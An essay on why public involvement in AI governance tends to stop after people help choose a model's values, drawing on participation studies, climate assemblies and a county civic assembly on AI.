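# Why public involvement fades between choosing AI values and monitoring deployed systems

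## The stages of public involvement and what monitoring means

Public participation means involving ordinary people in decisions that affect them, beyond voting in elections. Governments collect ideas from residents, hold hearings on draft laws and convene citizens' assemblies. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. AI developers have begun to borrow these methods to learn how people want AI models to behave. Most such schemes collect the public's views on what should happen, but far fewer give the same people a way to find out afterwards whether it did.

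In a hypothetical case, a company that makes an AI assistant convenes a panel of a hundred people. After several weekends of discussion, the panel agrees that when a user raises a contested political question, such as how much immigration a country should allow, the assistant should present both sides. The company writes this rule into the document that sets out how its model should behave, then releases the model and updates it several times over the next year. The panel has disbanded by then, which leaves open who checks that the model still follows the rule.

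Most of the story is plausible. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes objectivity as ChatGPT's default on topics where political or cultural viewpoints compete, intended to help users explore several perspectives. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that OpenAI has also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

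*Value specification* means deciding how an AI model should behave, including how it should settle conflicts between aims, and writing this down. The resulting document is a *model specification*. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, though little independent guidance exists on how to write them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an attempt to describe a good character. Outsiders will probably find it easier to check a model's conduct against a rule such as "present both sides" than against a virtue such as fairness.

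Developers use a language model's specification as a target for training. They collect prompts, have people or other models grade the answers against the specification, and adjust the model so that highly graded answers become more likely. In a technique called deliberative alignment, they also train the model to reason through the relevant written policies before it replies. This training makes the model tend to follow its specification, but unlike a computer executing a program, it sometimes doesn't.

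OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the exceptions. Training may lag behind a change in the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training process covers every situation that arises once millions of people use a model, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. Some of the gap is deliberate, since OpenAI usually writes the text up to three months ahead of what its models do. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that when the company issued its latest version in October 2026, it conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The assistant could therefore break the panel's rule even if the document included it word for word.

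Monitoring is also harder because many rules in a specification are defaults. OpenAI separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from default behaviours that users and developers can change. Objectivity is a default, though only an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI separately promises that in its own products it will never use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity. Suppose someone posts a screenshot of a one-sided answer about immigration. It may show a breach, or it may equally show the assistant obeying a user who asked for a debate speech or a business that built a campaign tool on the model. The screenshot alone is not enough to tell, so a serious check requires access to the instructions as well as the answers.

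### The policy cycle and the life of an AI system

Scholars of government call the sequence of stages in a public decision the *policy cycle*. The OECD's *Identifying Systemic Challenges for Citizen Participation in Policymaking* uses the common five-stage version. At agenda-setting, people recognise that a problem exists and needs a remedy. Design, which the OECD calls policy formulation, means developing options. At the decision stage, an authority adopts a binding text. Implementation is everything done to apply that text, and evaluation means assessing how it was applied and what resulted.

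The public can take part at every stage. In its guidelines for officials, the OECD (2022) suggests petitions for agenda-setting, online comments on draft laws for design, and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend public money, for the decision stage. Citizens can help deliver a service during implementation, then give feedback on it or follow published data about its progress during evaluation.

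An AI system goes through roughly six stages: problem choice, design, training, pre-release testing, deployment and updating. These correspond to the stages of the policy cycle as follows.

| Policy cycle | AI system | The political-questions example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Problem choice | The company decides that political bias needs a rule |
| Design | Design | The panel compares "both sides" with other options, such as declining to answer |
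| Decision | Design (adopting the specification) | The company writes the rule into its specification |
| Implementation | Training, pre-release testing, deployment | Engineers train the model, testers sample its answers, users get access |
| Evaluation | Monitoring during deployment, and updating in response | Someone checks the answers after release and again after each update |

The stages at the bottom of the table match only loosely. A government that has built a bridge or introduced a benefit can usually treat implementation as finished and then evaluate it, whereas AI developers keep changing their systems. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record six new or altered ChatGPT models between 3 March and 9 July 2026. OpenAI also revised the specification in September, October and December 2025, and again in August and October 2026. Each change to a model can require more training and testing,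 and each change to the specification reopens a decision that the public may think it has already helped to make. Even a thorough evaluation covers only one version, which may soon be replaced.

### Testing before release and monitoring after it

*Monitoring* here means repeatedly checking, after launch, how a policy or system behaves and whether its makers keep their promises about it. It differs from pre-release evaluation, in which testers put questions to a model that the public does not yet use and the results help the developer decide whether to release it.

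Writers on participation often conflate evaluation with monitoring, partly because neighbouring fields use "evaluation" for different stages. Policy analysts evaluate after implementation, while technology designers commonly evaluate before the product ships. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how user-centred designers involve people to identify needs and then to assess design ideas. The OECD adds to the confusion by treating evaluation and monitoring as one stage. A claim that the public "took part in evaluation" might thus refer to an afternoon with a prototype, a satisfaction survey two years after launch or a standing committee that meets every month, and only the committee counts as monitoring.

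Events after release show why the distinction matters. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. According to its release notes, the company had meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but its automated monitoring then detected a rise in content flags. Any checks OpenAI ran beforehand had not stopped the release. In January 2026 the company accidentally reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking at one of its settings, and it did not restore the earlier level until 4 February. Neither episode concerned political balance, but an update that makes answers shorter could unintentionally cause a model to leave out the second side of an argument.

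Monitoring the panel's rule means watching both its text and the model's behaviour. Somebody has to check the text in case the company weakens or drops the rule, which is fairly easy as long as the company publishes every version. When the October 2026 Model Spec appeared, Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version and noticed that OpenAI had moved its principle on controlling side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can. Anyone with patience could have done the same. Watching behaviour is harder because it takes many prompts on many topics, from users of different political leanings, and somebody has to repeat the exercise whenever the model changes.

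At present the developers do most of this second job themselves. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the specification's assertions as possible with a small number of examples, along with a chart of how well successive models complied. This is more useful than a promise alone, but one company still writes the rule, chooses the test questions and decides how to mark the answers. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make their models follow their specifications and report how far they succeed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to describe intended behaviour in reports on their models, and GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* treats this as a way to help the EU's AI Office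 assess how signatories reduce risk. Both measures would give regulators and researchers more information, but neither would give the hundred people on the panel a role in monitoring.

### Two scales of public influence

People can take part in a stage without influencing it, and two scales for grading that influence recur throughout the literature. The older comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes. The ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes, which Arnstein classed as non-participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are forms of tokenism. People on these rungs may receive information, speak and even sit on advisory committees, but those in power keep the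 right to ignore them. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, count as citizen power. Arnstein argued that participation without a transfer of power is an empty ritual that lets officials claim they listened.

The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) has a milder scale with five levels, each defined by what the organiser promises the public. At the *inform* level, the organiser promises to keep people up to date. At the *consult* level, it promises to listen and to explain how their input affected the outcome. At the *involve* level, it promises to work with people throughout so that the options reflect their concerns, and at the *collaborate* level, to seek their advice on the solution and adopt as much of it as possible. At the *empower* level, it promises to carry out what they decide. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research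 body, uses the same five names for participation in AI.

Arnstein wrote as a critic, and her ladder includes rungs for outright deception. The IAP2 spectrum starts at honest information, and organisers use it to choose a level of involvement, which may properly be modest if their purpose is modest. This leniency lets a company place almost any contact with the public on the spectrum. Research on AI suggests that the lower levels are the most common. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 papers whose authors called their work participatory and interviewed 12 of those authors. Most projects consulted people on narrow details of a system and did not let them make the important design decisions.

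Both scales measure influence over a decision, but neither accounts for time, which is a serious omission for monitoring. If the company had promised to adopt whatever the panel decided, the panel would have been at "empower" when it settled the rule. A year later, its members might learn about the assistant from the news, which barely counts as "inform". A single level would be misleading, so the arrangement needs a level for each stage.

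The spectrum can be adapted to cover monitoring. A company would inform people by publishing its compliance scores and consult them by inviting comments on those scores. It would collaborate by holding a *participatory audit*, an examination of a working system in which affected people help choose the questions, gather evidence or judge the results. It would empower people by letting a lay body require corrections. Public bodies seldom go that far. Even the OECD, which recommends civic monitoring and devotes part of its guidelines to it, gives people who monitor less standing than people who help make choices. It classifies civic monitoring as consultation, but participatory budgeting as engagement, the highest of its three levels.

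### Lay oversight and its near relations

*Lay oversight* is monitoring by people who did not make the system and were not chosen for technical expertise. Several familiar practices are similar enough to be confused with it.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an assistant's answers are the most common way for users to give feedback on a deployed system. User feedback does have effects. OpenAI credited it for changes to the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. But a user who presses a button sees only their own conversation and isn't entitled to a reply. Delgado and colleagues place feedback for optimisation among the activities that other scholars call "data labor", work that keeps a system running without giving the worker a say in it. On political questions, the feedback may even be misleading, because users who share the slant of a one-sided answer have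 every reason to like it.

Opinion polls have a different weakness. A poll can usefully show that half the population believes the assistant leans left, but most respondents will never have tested that belief. The OECD nonetheless lists polls and surveys among the ways to include citizens in evaluation. Another weakness is that pollsters write the questions in advance. Critics cited by Delgado and colleagues use "pseudo-participation" for design exercises in which people merely select or rate options that somebody else has drawn up, and the same complaint applies to polls.

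Expert audits come much closer to meeting the definition. A competent auditor with access to the model can run ten thousand political prompts and count how often the answer includes an opposing argument, which no panel of volunteers could do by hand. But the count doesn't show whether the opposing argument was presented fairly, or which opinions deserve to be treated as a "side". The company consulted the public to get these judgements. Auditors could produce a sample of answers for lay people to judge. An audit by specialists alone doesn't meet the definition, however independent they are.

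Lay oversight also does not require everyone to keep watch all the time. The OECD observes that constant participation would not help a national government do its daily business, and that citizens have neither the time nor the desire for it. The same is surely true of software. A small group can check on everyone else's behalf if it has a *mandate*, meaning a formally defined task, powers and term. For the rule on political questions, the group's task would be to judge samples of answers from whichever version of the model is in use. Its powers would have to include seeing the instructions behind those answers, and its term would have to outlast the next few updates. The company would need to accept a *duty to respond*, meaning an obligation to answer the group's findings in public and give its reasons.

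## How much participation drops after the early stages

In the example, the hundred panellists helped to choose a rule but had no part in checking it. People who complain that this happens often may mean that fewer schemes involve the public in monitoring than in choosing what to do, that the public has less power when it monitors than it had earlier, or that its monitoring stops sooner than its other involvement. Only the first claim would be true of a city that holds fifty consultations a year and has one strong, long-lived inspection panel. Researchers have counted schemes by stage reasonably well, but they have measured the public's power only roughly and have hardly studied how long its involvement lasts.

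### How many schemes reach the late stages

The most direct count comes from science and technology policy. Phillips, Nyake and Shrma (2023), in *Democratic Engagement and Public Policy*, searched the English-language literature on public engagement with subjects such as genetically modified food, biofuels and health. They narrowed more than 700 results to 82 publications from 1992 to 2014 and recorded which stages of the policy cycle each covered. They also scored the public's influence at each stage on the IAP2 spectrum, from 1 for "inform" to 5 for "empower".

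| Stage | Publications covering it | Share of the 82 | Average influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 66 | 80% | 2.5 |
| Design | 65 | 79% | 3.0 |
| Decision | 56 | 68% | 3.1 |
| Implementation | 18 | 22% | 1.8 |
| Evaluation | 24 | 29% | 3.3 |

The number of publications stays fairly high until the decision, then falls sharply. It is lowest at implementation and rises slightly at evaluation, but there are still almost three publications on agenda-setting for every one on evaluation.

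Phillips and colleagues also tabulated how many publications covered each pair of stages. Of the 66 that dealt with agenda-setting, 59 also dealt with design, 50 (76%) with decisions, and only 17 (26%) with evaluation. These figures count publications rather than schemes, so they don't show that three-quarters of the schemes that let people set the agenda excluded them from the evaluation. Seven of the 82 publications are works of theory, and others may have been written before any evaluation took place. For example, a 2010 paper about a citizens' jury held in 2009 could not have reported that the jurors came back in 2014 to see what had become of their advice. The true rate at which schemes continue public involvement through to evaluation could therefore be higher or lower than 26%.

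The same table suggests that monitoring is rarer than the 24 publications on evaluation imply. If members of the public repeatedly check a policy while officials apply it, an account of their work ought to touch on both implementation and evaluation. Only five publications did. Phillips and colleagues found this surprising, because administrators increasingly draw up their evaluation plans alongside their implementation plans and track results as they go. The likeliest explanation is that much of the "evaluation" in this literature consisted of a single exercise after the event. (The paper's tables do not agree perfectly. Another one lists six publications that covered all five stages, which is impossible if only five covered the last two. An error of that size hardly matters beside a gap of 42.)

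### Whether AI projects are an exception

AI projects appear to be an exception to the drop in participation after the early stages. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian settings. The paper recorded each stage at which people took part, so a project could count at more than one. People took part in problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72, evaluation in 57 and deployment in 33. Participation was scarcest while engineers were building the system, with 16 projects at model training and 9 at model development.

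The atlas has no stage called monitoring. Counting both "governance" and "evaluation" as monitoring would make the drop almost disappear, but neither label is a good substitute. The atlas's projects use mechanisms that range from oversight boards and complaint channels to licences that let a community control its own data. Such a licence gives people real authority over a system but doesn't involve anyone in checking how the system behaves.

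"Evaluation" is the more misleading word, since in AI it often refers to tests before release. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence from interviews with 11 people, ten of them in social security, who worked on algorithms for public bodies in the Netherlands. Evaluation came up 90 times in the interviews and monitoring 10 times, the fewest of any phase of a system's life. Interviewees often said that advisers' role in evaluation came before deployment. One developer said that "we don't monitor what the municipalities are doing with the results".

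These counts measure how often practitioners talked about a phase, whoever was involved in it, though people sometimes cite them as measures of public involvement. Even a remark that somebody was missing from a phase counted as a mention. The interviewers also asked a block of questions about development but had no equivalent block about what came afterwards. The interviews do show that people who run such systems distinguish evaluation from monitoring and have much less to say about monitoring. The public barely featured at any phase. Interviewees mentioned developers 189 times and the people affected by the systems 22 times. Dankloff and colleagues concluded that citizens were absent throughout, so participation in these projects had no early peak to fall from.

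If the atlas's evaluation figure consists largely of pre-release testing, deployment is the better stage to compare with problem formulation. It has less than 40% as many projects, which is a steep drop, though less steep than the one in science policy. Some of the 57 evaluation projects surely involved checks on working systems, so the real figure for monitoring could be higher than the deployment figure. Finding out how much higher would require checking the individual records.

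Mushkani's choice of cases also helps to explain the high figure for governance. The atlas began with an existing collection of 95 projects on trustworthy AI. Mushkani then added cases, partly to broaden its coverage of governance, including public registers of the algorithms cities use. A project qualified only if its documents described a way for people to influence decisions, which ruled out ordinary user testing. The searches relied mainly on English and German sources and were more likely to find projects with good websites. Mushkani warns that the counts describe the dataset and should not be used to estimate how common each kind of participation is. The oversight cases are also among the less certain ones, since nine of the 24 records Mushkani marked for further review concern participatory governance or public consultation.

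The atlas also suggests that lay oversight is unusual. Mushkani gave each project a single label for its main form of participation. The most common were community-led initiative (39 projects), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22). Only six projects were participatory audits and three were co-governance, in which the public shares control. Together, those nine make up 7% of the atlas. Some community-led projects may well monitor their own systems too, so the number with lay oversight could be higher than nine. But very few projects in the atlas were set up mainly to let affected people examine a working AI system.

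The atlas therefore complicates the claim that participation drops, but does not refute it. Participation in these projects dips during the technical work in the middle, then partly recovers. The atlas also undermines a common generalisation about who defines the problem. A year earlier, *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) had concluded from the literature that experts usually keep control of both problem definition and governance after deployment. In the atlas, the public takes part most often in problem definition. The entry rule probably accounts for much of the difference, since it excluded projects in which experts made every decision.

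In the commercial companies covered by *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), participation seems to start low and peak shortly before release. The paper draws on a survey of 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one particular system each had worked on, and interviews with ten of them. Outsiders mainly took part by trying out prototypes (42%) or in usability tests (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late in development, once there was something to show, and none described working out a system's purpose together with its users. Only 4% of those surveyed had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. The survey was about development, so it doesn't show what happened afterwards.

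Monitoring gets less attention even in official advice. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups, and noted their reasons for involving outsiders. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted to shift decision-making power towards affected people, while fifteen wanted to enable public scrutiny and monitoring, and some of those fifteen were thinking more of independent auditors than of ordinary citizens. A company that followed the typical guidance document would have a much clearer reason to convene a panel at the start than to keep one going after deployment.

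### Health programmes, where communities do much of the work

In some health policy, the public participates more in the later stages than in the early ones. Rahbari Bonab, Rajabi and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable political commitment is necessary for institutionalizing community participation in health policy-making*, studied food and nutrition policy in Iran by reviewing 42 resolutions that a national council passed between 2003 and 2017 and interviewing eight policy-makers, experts and representatives of non-governmental organisations. They found no public participation when officials identified problems, set the agenda and designed policies. At implementation and evaluation, two of their eight assessments recorded some participation and six recorded none. The examples include measures to reduce trans fats and to remove baking soda from bread.

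This is a weak counterexample, because all the participation that the researchers found was at the "inform" level. Shoppers who are told that their bread no longer contains baking soda are not monitoring the bakeries. The study covers one policy area in one country, and it is better evidence that participation can be close to zero at every stage than that it can grow towards the end. Participation differed less between stages than it did from what the law calls for. The researchers interpret Iran's constitution and general health policies as calling for participation at the "empower" level.

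*Community Participation in Health Systems Research* (George et al., 2015), a review of 260 articles on health programmes in low- and middle-income countries, is a much larger exception. Communities helped to carry out the programme in 95% of the articles, but helped to define the problem in only 18%. They took part in monitoring or evaluation in 24%, so participation was no lower at that stage than at the start. *The community as an active part in the implementation of interventions*, a 2023 review of 175 articles on tuberculosis, used the same categories but found more communities involved in defining needs and problems and fewer in carrying out the work.

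The table below compares these reviews with the earlier counts. The categories match only approximately, and the shares for the AI atlas are for problem formulation, deployment and evaluation.

| Study | Cases | Defining the problem | Carrying out the policy or programme | Evaluation or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | 82 publications on science and technology policy | 80% | 22% | 29% |
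| Mushkani | 131 AI projects | 65% | 25% | 44% |
| George and colleagues | 260 articles on health programmes | 18% | 95% | 24% |
| *The community as an active part in the implementation of interventions* | 175 articles on tuberculosis | 63% | 52% | 34% |

The middle column varies most, probably because of the kind of work involved. Organisers of a health programme in a poor district may need residents to visit households and pass on advice at the implementation stage, but regulators of genetically modified crops have no such need. Taking part in this way can also burden people without giving them influence. *Community Participation in Primary Healthcare in the South Sudan Boma Health Initiative* describes a policy that community leaders were expected to put into practice without being given money or training. A high figure for implementation may thus reflect who does the work more than who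 is in charge.

Participation in evaluation and monitoring varies far less between studies. The public takes part in roughly a quarter to a third of cases in three of the studies, and in somewhat under half in the AI atlas, where the label is doubtful. All four studies left out schemes with no participation, and the shares would be lower if those were included. The evidence supports the claim that most documented schemes never involve the public in monitoring. It also supports the claim that participation drops between the early stages and monitoring in science policy and, less securely, in AI. In the health programmes that George and colleagues reviewed, organisers neglected the public at both the early and late stages.

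### Whether the public has less power at the late stages

Few people get to evaluate science and technology policy, but those who do have more influence, on average, than participants at any other stage. The average influence score for evaluation is 3.3, between "involve" and "collaborate". Agenda-setting, where participation is most common, averages only 2.5. The public has the least influence at implementation, where the average is 1.8, below "consult", and none of the publications described empowerment.

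The breakdown behind the averages also shows that evaluation involved the public less often than the early stages did, but more deeply when it did. Phillips and colleagues found collaboration or empowerment at the evaluation stage in 14% of the 82 publications, about half of those that covered the stage. For agenda-setting the figure was 19%, less than a quarter of those that covered it. A citizen looking for a serious role would still have found more openings at the decision stage, where 26% of the publications described collaboration or empowerment, because many more schemes invited the public to take part there.

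The 3.3 average may be unreliable because it is based on 24 publications, only about three of which described empowerment at the evaluation stage. It may also reflect which agencies involve the public so late. An agency that routinely consults the public on every new rule will pull down the average for the early stages, while only an unusually committed agency is likely to ask citizens to judge its results. If more agencies did so, the evaluation-stage average might well fall.

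More seriously, the scores record which methods organisers used, not how much effect participants had. Phillips and colleagues list citizens' juries as an example of empowerment, even though by their own description a jury delivers its conclusions in a report or at a press conference. Whoever commissioned the jury can ignore those conclusions. The researchers could not establish that any of the exercises had directly influenced a policy, and they complain that much of the literature treats an exercise as valuable merely because it took place. The high score for evaluation means that organisers chose more intensive methods at that stage, but it does not show that anyone corrected a policy because of what the public found.

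The usual evidence on how much power participants have over AI concerns the design stage. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 "participatory AI initiatives" to show that participation seldom goes beyond consultation. The review is by Delgado and colleagues, and the 80 "initiatives" are the design papers they reviewed. That sample can't show whether people lose power after launch, though readers could easily take the result as a finding about deployed systems that the public had tried and failed to govern.

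It does show that participants had little power to lose. People helped shape the user interface in all 80 papers, but only eight gave them any input into how the model worked, such as which features it used or where it set the threshold for a decision. The number that involved people in shaping the system's purpose and scope was also eight. No paper gave participants the option of deciding against AI altogether. If the company in the example had followed this practice, it would have asked the panel how the assistant's answers should look on the screen and decided the rule on political questions itself.

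The belief that people who take part in monitoring have less power than those who take part earlier is unproven, and the only study that scores every stage suggests the opposite. The data do support a narrower claim about implementation, at least in science and technology policy, where officials who involved the public at that stage mostly just gave it information.

### Whether public monitoring ends sooner

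Almost nobody has measured how long public monitoring lasts. Mushkani's atlas comes closest, since it gives a start year for every project, but it gives an end year for only 29 of the 131. It lists 79 projects as active. The other projects without an end year may still be running in some form, or they may have lapsed without anyone updating the website. Even complete dates would only partly answer the question, because a project can easily continue after the public stops taking part. In the example, the assistant is still in use a year after the panel disbanded, so such an atlas could accurately list it as active.

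The 29 known end years can't be used to estimate how long the other projects lasted. Suppose ten monitoring panels start work in 2021. Three stop after two years, and the other seven are still meeting in 2026. A researcher who looked only at panels with an end date would report an average life of two years, although most of the panels had already lasted five. The risk of this error is greater when many projects are young, and 96 of those in the atlas began in 2021 or later. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they solve it by including the survivors in the calculation. Researchers could do the same for public monitoring only if they knew which panels are still meeting.

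Delgado and colleagues offer some evidence on how long participation lasts, though it concerns design. In 68 of the 80 papers they reviewed, researchers drew out people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and in 57 of those 68 they did so only once. Eighteen of the 80 papers described going back to the same people, and three described involving community members throughout the project. Brief involvement is evidently normal in AI research even before there is a system to monitor. This makes it hard to argue that monitoring ends sooner than other participation, since even a monitoring group that meets only twice lasts longer than a single design session.

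The OECD.AI article also reports, from fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, that even highly participatory processes often dissolved once a system had launched and control went back to whoever had built or commissioned it. This first-hand account is useful, but it doesn't include a count of how often this happened. Because the people it describes took part in design and never became monitors, it is evidence that few schemes reach monitoring, not that monitoring soon stops once it has begun.

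Individual cases show that participatory arrangements can be short-lived. Iran's health ministry set up a Social Department in 2015, which later created provincial and national health assemblies. After a new minister took office in 2018, the department disappeared from the ministry's structure and another office took over its duties. Monitoring was not the department's main task, however. Cases like this also get noticed because something happened to them, and a few of them can't show how long such arrangements usually last.

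None of the studies above followed schemes over time. Each used a collection of publications or documented cases, classified by the stages they covered, so any drop in participation within a scheme has to be inferred. To find out whether public monitoring ends early, researchers would have to enrol schemes at the start and check every year whether members of the public were still taking part, at which stage and with what powers. They would have to keep failed schemes in the sample, including panels that stopped meeting without any announcement, and separate panels that fell apart from those that finished an agreed term.

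## Why organisers and participants stop before monitoring

The company in the example asked a hundred people for a rule, and the panel's job ended when they supplied it, without anyone dismissing them. The histories of particular assemblies and task forces help explain why so many schemes end this way, which counts of schemes can't do. The best-documented cause is that sponsors write mandates and budgets that run out when the group hands in its report. New York City's attempt to examine its own algorithms also shows how little a body can do without information. Some members do drop out, though how many depends heavily on what organisers ask of them. Sponsors may also avoid monitoring because it brings them criticism, and complaint channels may take the place of monitoring, but these two explanations, while plausible, are largely untested.

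### Mandates that end with the report

Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to consider how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Its 108 members reported in September 2020, and the government promised a "comprehensive and point-by-point response". openDemocracy's *Scrutiny and citizens' assemblies* reports that a committee of MPs rebuked the government for breaking that promise, and that a few days later, on 9 September 2021, assembly members went to Parliament to remind politicians of the anniversary.

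Once an assembly of this kind has reported, its members go home and the organisations that designed and ran it move on to other work. openDemocracy calls the lack of continuing scrutiny a limitation of the design.

The assembly still had some influence. Smith (2024) reports in *Climate Assemblies* that the Climate Change Committee, which advises the UK government on its emissions targets, used the recommendations to frame its advice on the country's sixth carbon budget. But without the promised reply, the members had no official record of which proposals the government had accepted and no standing to demand one.

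Scotland's Climate Assembly had much more follow-up, so it is the more informative case. The Scottish Parliament legislated for it, and the government had to respond to the assembly's report within six months. About a hundred members met online for seven weekends between November 2020 and March 2021, and Parliament received their 81 recommendations that June. The government's 162-page response came in December.

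The original plan gave members no chance to judge that response. The organisers added an eighth weekend in February 2022, as Einhauser recounts in *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?* (2025). Members read an assessment by the assembly's expert advisers, questioned two ministers and issued a statement of general dissatisfaction. The assembly's secretariat, mostly civil servants on loan, kept working for a year after the main sessions. It tracked the recommendations, promoted them within the civil service and helped members hold nine meetings with ministers. A parliamentary committee took evidence from the assembly twice but produced neither a report nor a letter.

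In a survey of members at the end of the seventh weekend, 99% expressed interest in staying involved in some form. The Scottish Government gave a grant to Involve and Democratic Society, which had designed and facilitated the sessions, to support a network of members. The two organisations' *Continuing the Journey* (2022) shows that some of those who joined had monitoring in mind. One imagined "focus groups monitoring the government response to specific recommendations", and others pictured a ninth weekend at which the whole assembly would measure the government's progress.

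The network's training consisted of three evening sessions, on dealing with the media, checking facts and lobbying politicians. Fact-checking would help anyone reading a government progress report, but the other two are mainly campaigning skills. The grant came with no right to information, no money beyond March 2022 and no deadline for the government to answer the members again. By the time the secretariat disbanded at the end of that month, a few volunteers had agreed to run future meetings, and the parliamentary committee had responded warmly to the idea of involving members in its scrutiny. Still, one of Einhauser's interviewees, who had represented the Scottish Green Party on the group that guided the assembly, recalled that nobody was left to keep pressure on the government.

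Einhauser compared each of the 81 recommendations with Scottish policy before and after the assembly, and asked whether the government would have made the same decision anyway. None could be shown to have changed a decision. The government had not taken up 30 of them, and another 10 matched decisions it had already made or would have made regardless. For 22 more, the government had not taken up one part, and another part was already policy. Einhauser could not determine the effect of the remaining 19.

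The thesis calls this "no impact", which is a little too strong. Einhauser assumed a recommendation had no effect unless the evidence showed one, and much of that evidence came from six interviews and two survey replies. The interviewees were organisers, advisers and researchers of the assembly, not the officials who had handled its report. Einhauser also thinks the assembly as a whole probably influenced two larger decisions, a power-sharing agreement between the governing party and the Greens and a strategy for heating buildings. A safer conclusion is that nobody has traced a change in Scottish policy to any single recommendation.

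The missing follow-up is only one possible reason. Of the 81 recommendations, 36 fell wholly or partly outside the Scottish Government's powers. Others covered things the government was already doing, partly because members had learned little about existing policy. Many had no deadline or measurable target, which made them harder to monitor. One was for clear guidelines on flexible working, to be applied when the government awards contracts. Such guidelines already existed, so anyone checking two years later could have marked the recommendation as fulfilled even if nothing had changed. A group that expected to return and check the results might have written recommendations that were easier to check, but nobody has tested this.

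The Scottish case also gives reason not to expect too much from a longer mandate. The assembly's members and secretariat scrutinised the government for about a year, with access to ministers that few assemblies get, but Einhauser still found no effect. The government had to respond, and it published a 162-page response, but it did not have to change any policy or report again later.

Other climate assemblies have had similar trouble. Smith reports that at least 200 took place between October 2019 and mid-2024, mostly in Europe, and that those involved generally focused on running the assembly and did relatively little to prepare for what came next. They seldom decided which officials, politicians or members would monitor the results. This criticism comes from a supporter, as Smith chairs a network that exists to improve climate assemblies. There is therefore good evidence that mandates end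 when assemblies deliver their recommendations, but much weaker evidence that extending them would change policy, although permanent assemblies in Brussels and Milan have at least avoided the abrupt ending.

### The Snohomish County assembly on AI

In 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State used the same method to decide how its government should use AI. The idea came partly from journalists who had obtained public records showing that city government workers in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy (Sanford, 2026, *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County*). Randomly selected residents met for three weekends, heard from specialists and voted on proposals. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 35 recommendations reached the 80% support needed to pass.

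The organisers' published plan gives the assembly no follow-up role. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes three weekends, after which the county council would formally receive the recommendations. Members presented their report on 8 July, and Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of it a few days later. Councillors had told KNKX that they would take the proposals seriously and consider adopting them into law, but gave no date for members to reconvene and hear the outcome. One member and two councillors were also due to discuss the experience in November at New America's online event *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a public conversation about lessons learned rather than an inspection.

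The members noticed the gap themselves and recommended a permanent "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, a participant, told KNKX that the board should classify each of the county's AI systems by risk and work out how to audit and report on them, since new issues would arise after the assembly ended. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the assembly also asked for regular reports and a continuing dialogue with residents.

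If the county creates this board, Snohomish will have done better than most places. The amount of lay oversight would depend on easily neglected details, such as how many seats go to ordinary residents, who chooses those residents and whether the board can demand records. County employees on the board would be checking their own employer. The board would also need standards. During the sessions, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit nearer 5%. Either limit would be far easier to monitor than most of Scotland's recommendations, if someone carries out the audits.

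Payments to members would not be the main obstacle to a standing panel. The organisers paid each participant $500 for the three weekends. At that rate, bringing 40 people back for one weekend every quarter would cost about $27,000 a year. Facilitators, childcare and technical help would raise the total, perhaps to several times that amount, but the county would no longer have to send 15,000 invitations to find members. A sponsor that wanted a standing panel could probably afford a modest one, but sponsors seldom want one.

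### What sponsors gain and what they risk

Public input is useful to a sponsor that has not yet made up its mind. Nate Nehring, one of the Snohomish councillors behind the assembly, told KNKX that it would help elected officials to know what the public expected. Jared Mead, another councillor, thought some of the ideas would be unworkable but others would be excellent ones the council could not have come up with. The sponsor can also say truthfully that it listened. A monitoring panel mostly reports failures, usually of something the sponsor has already announced and paid for.

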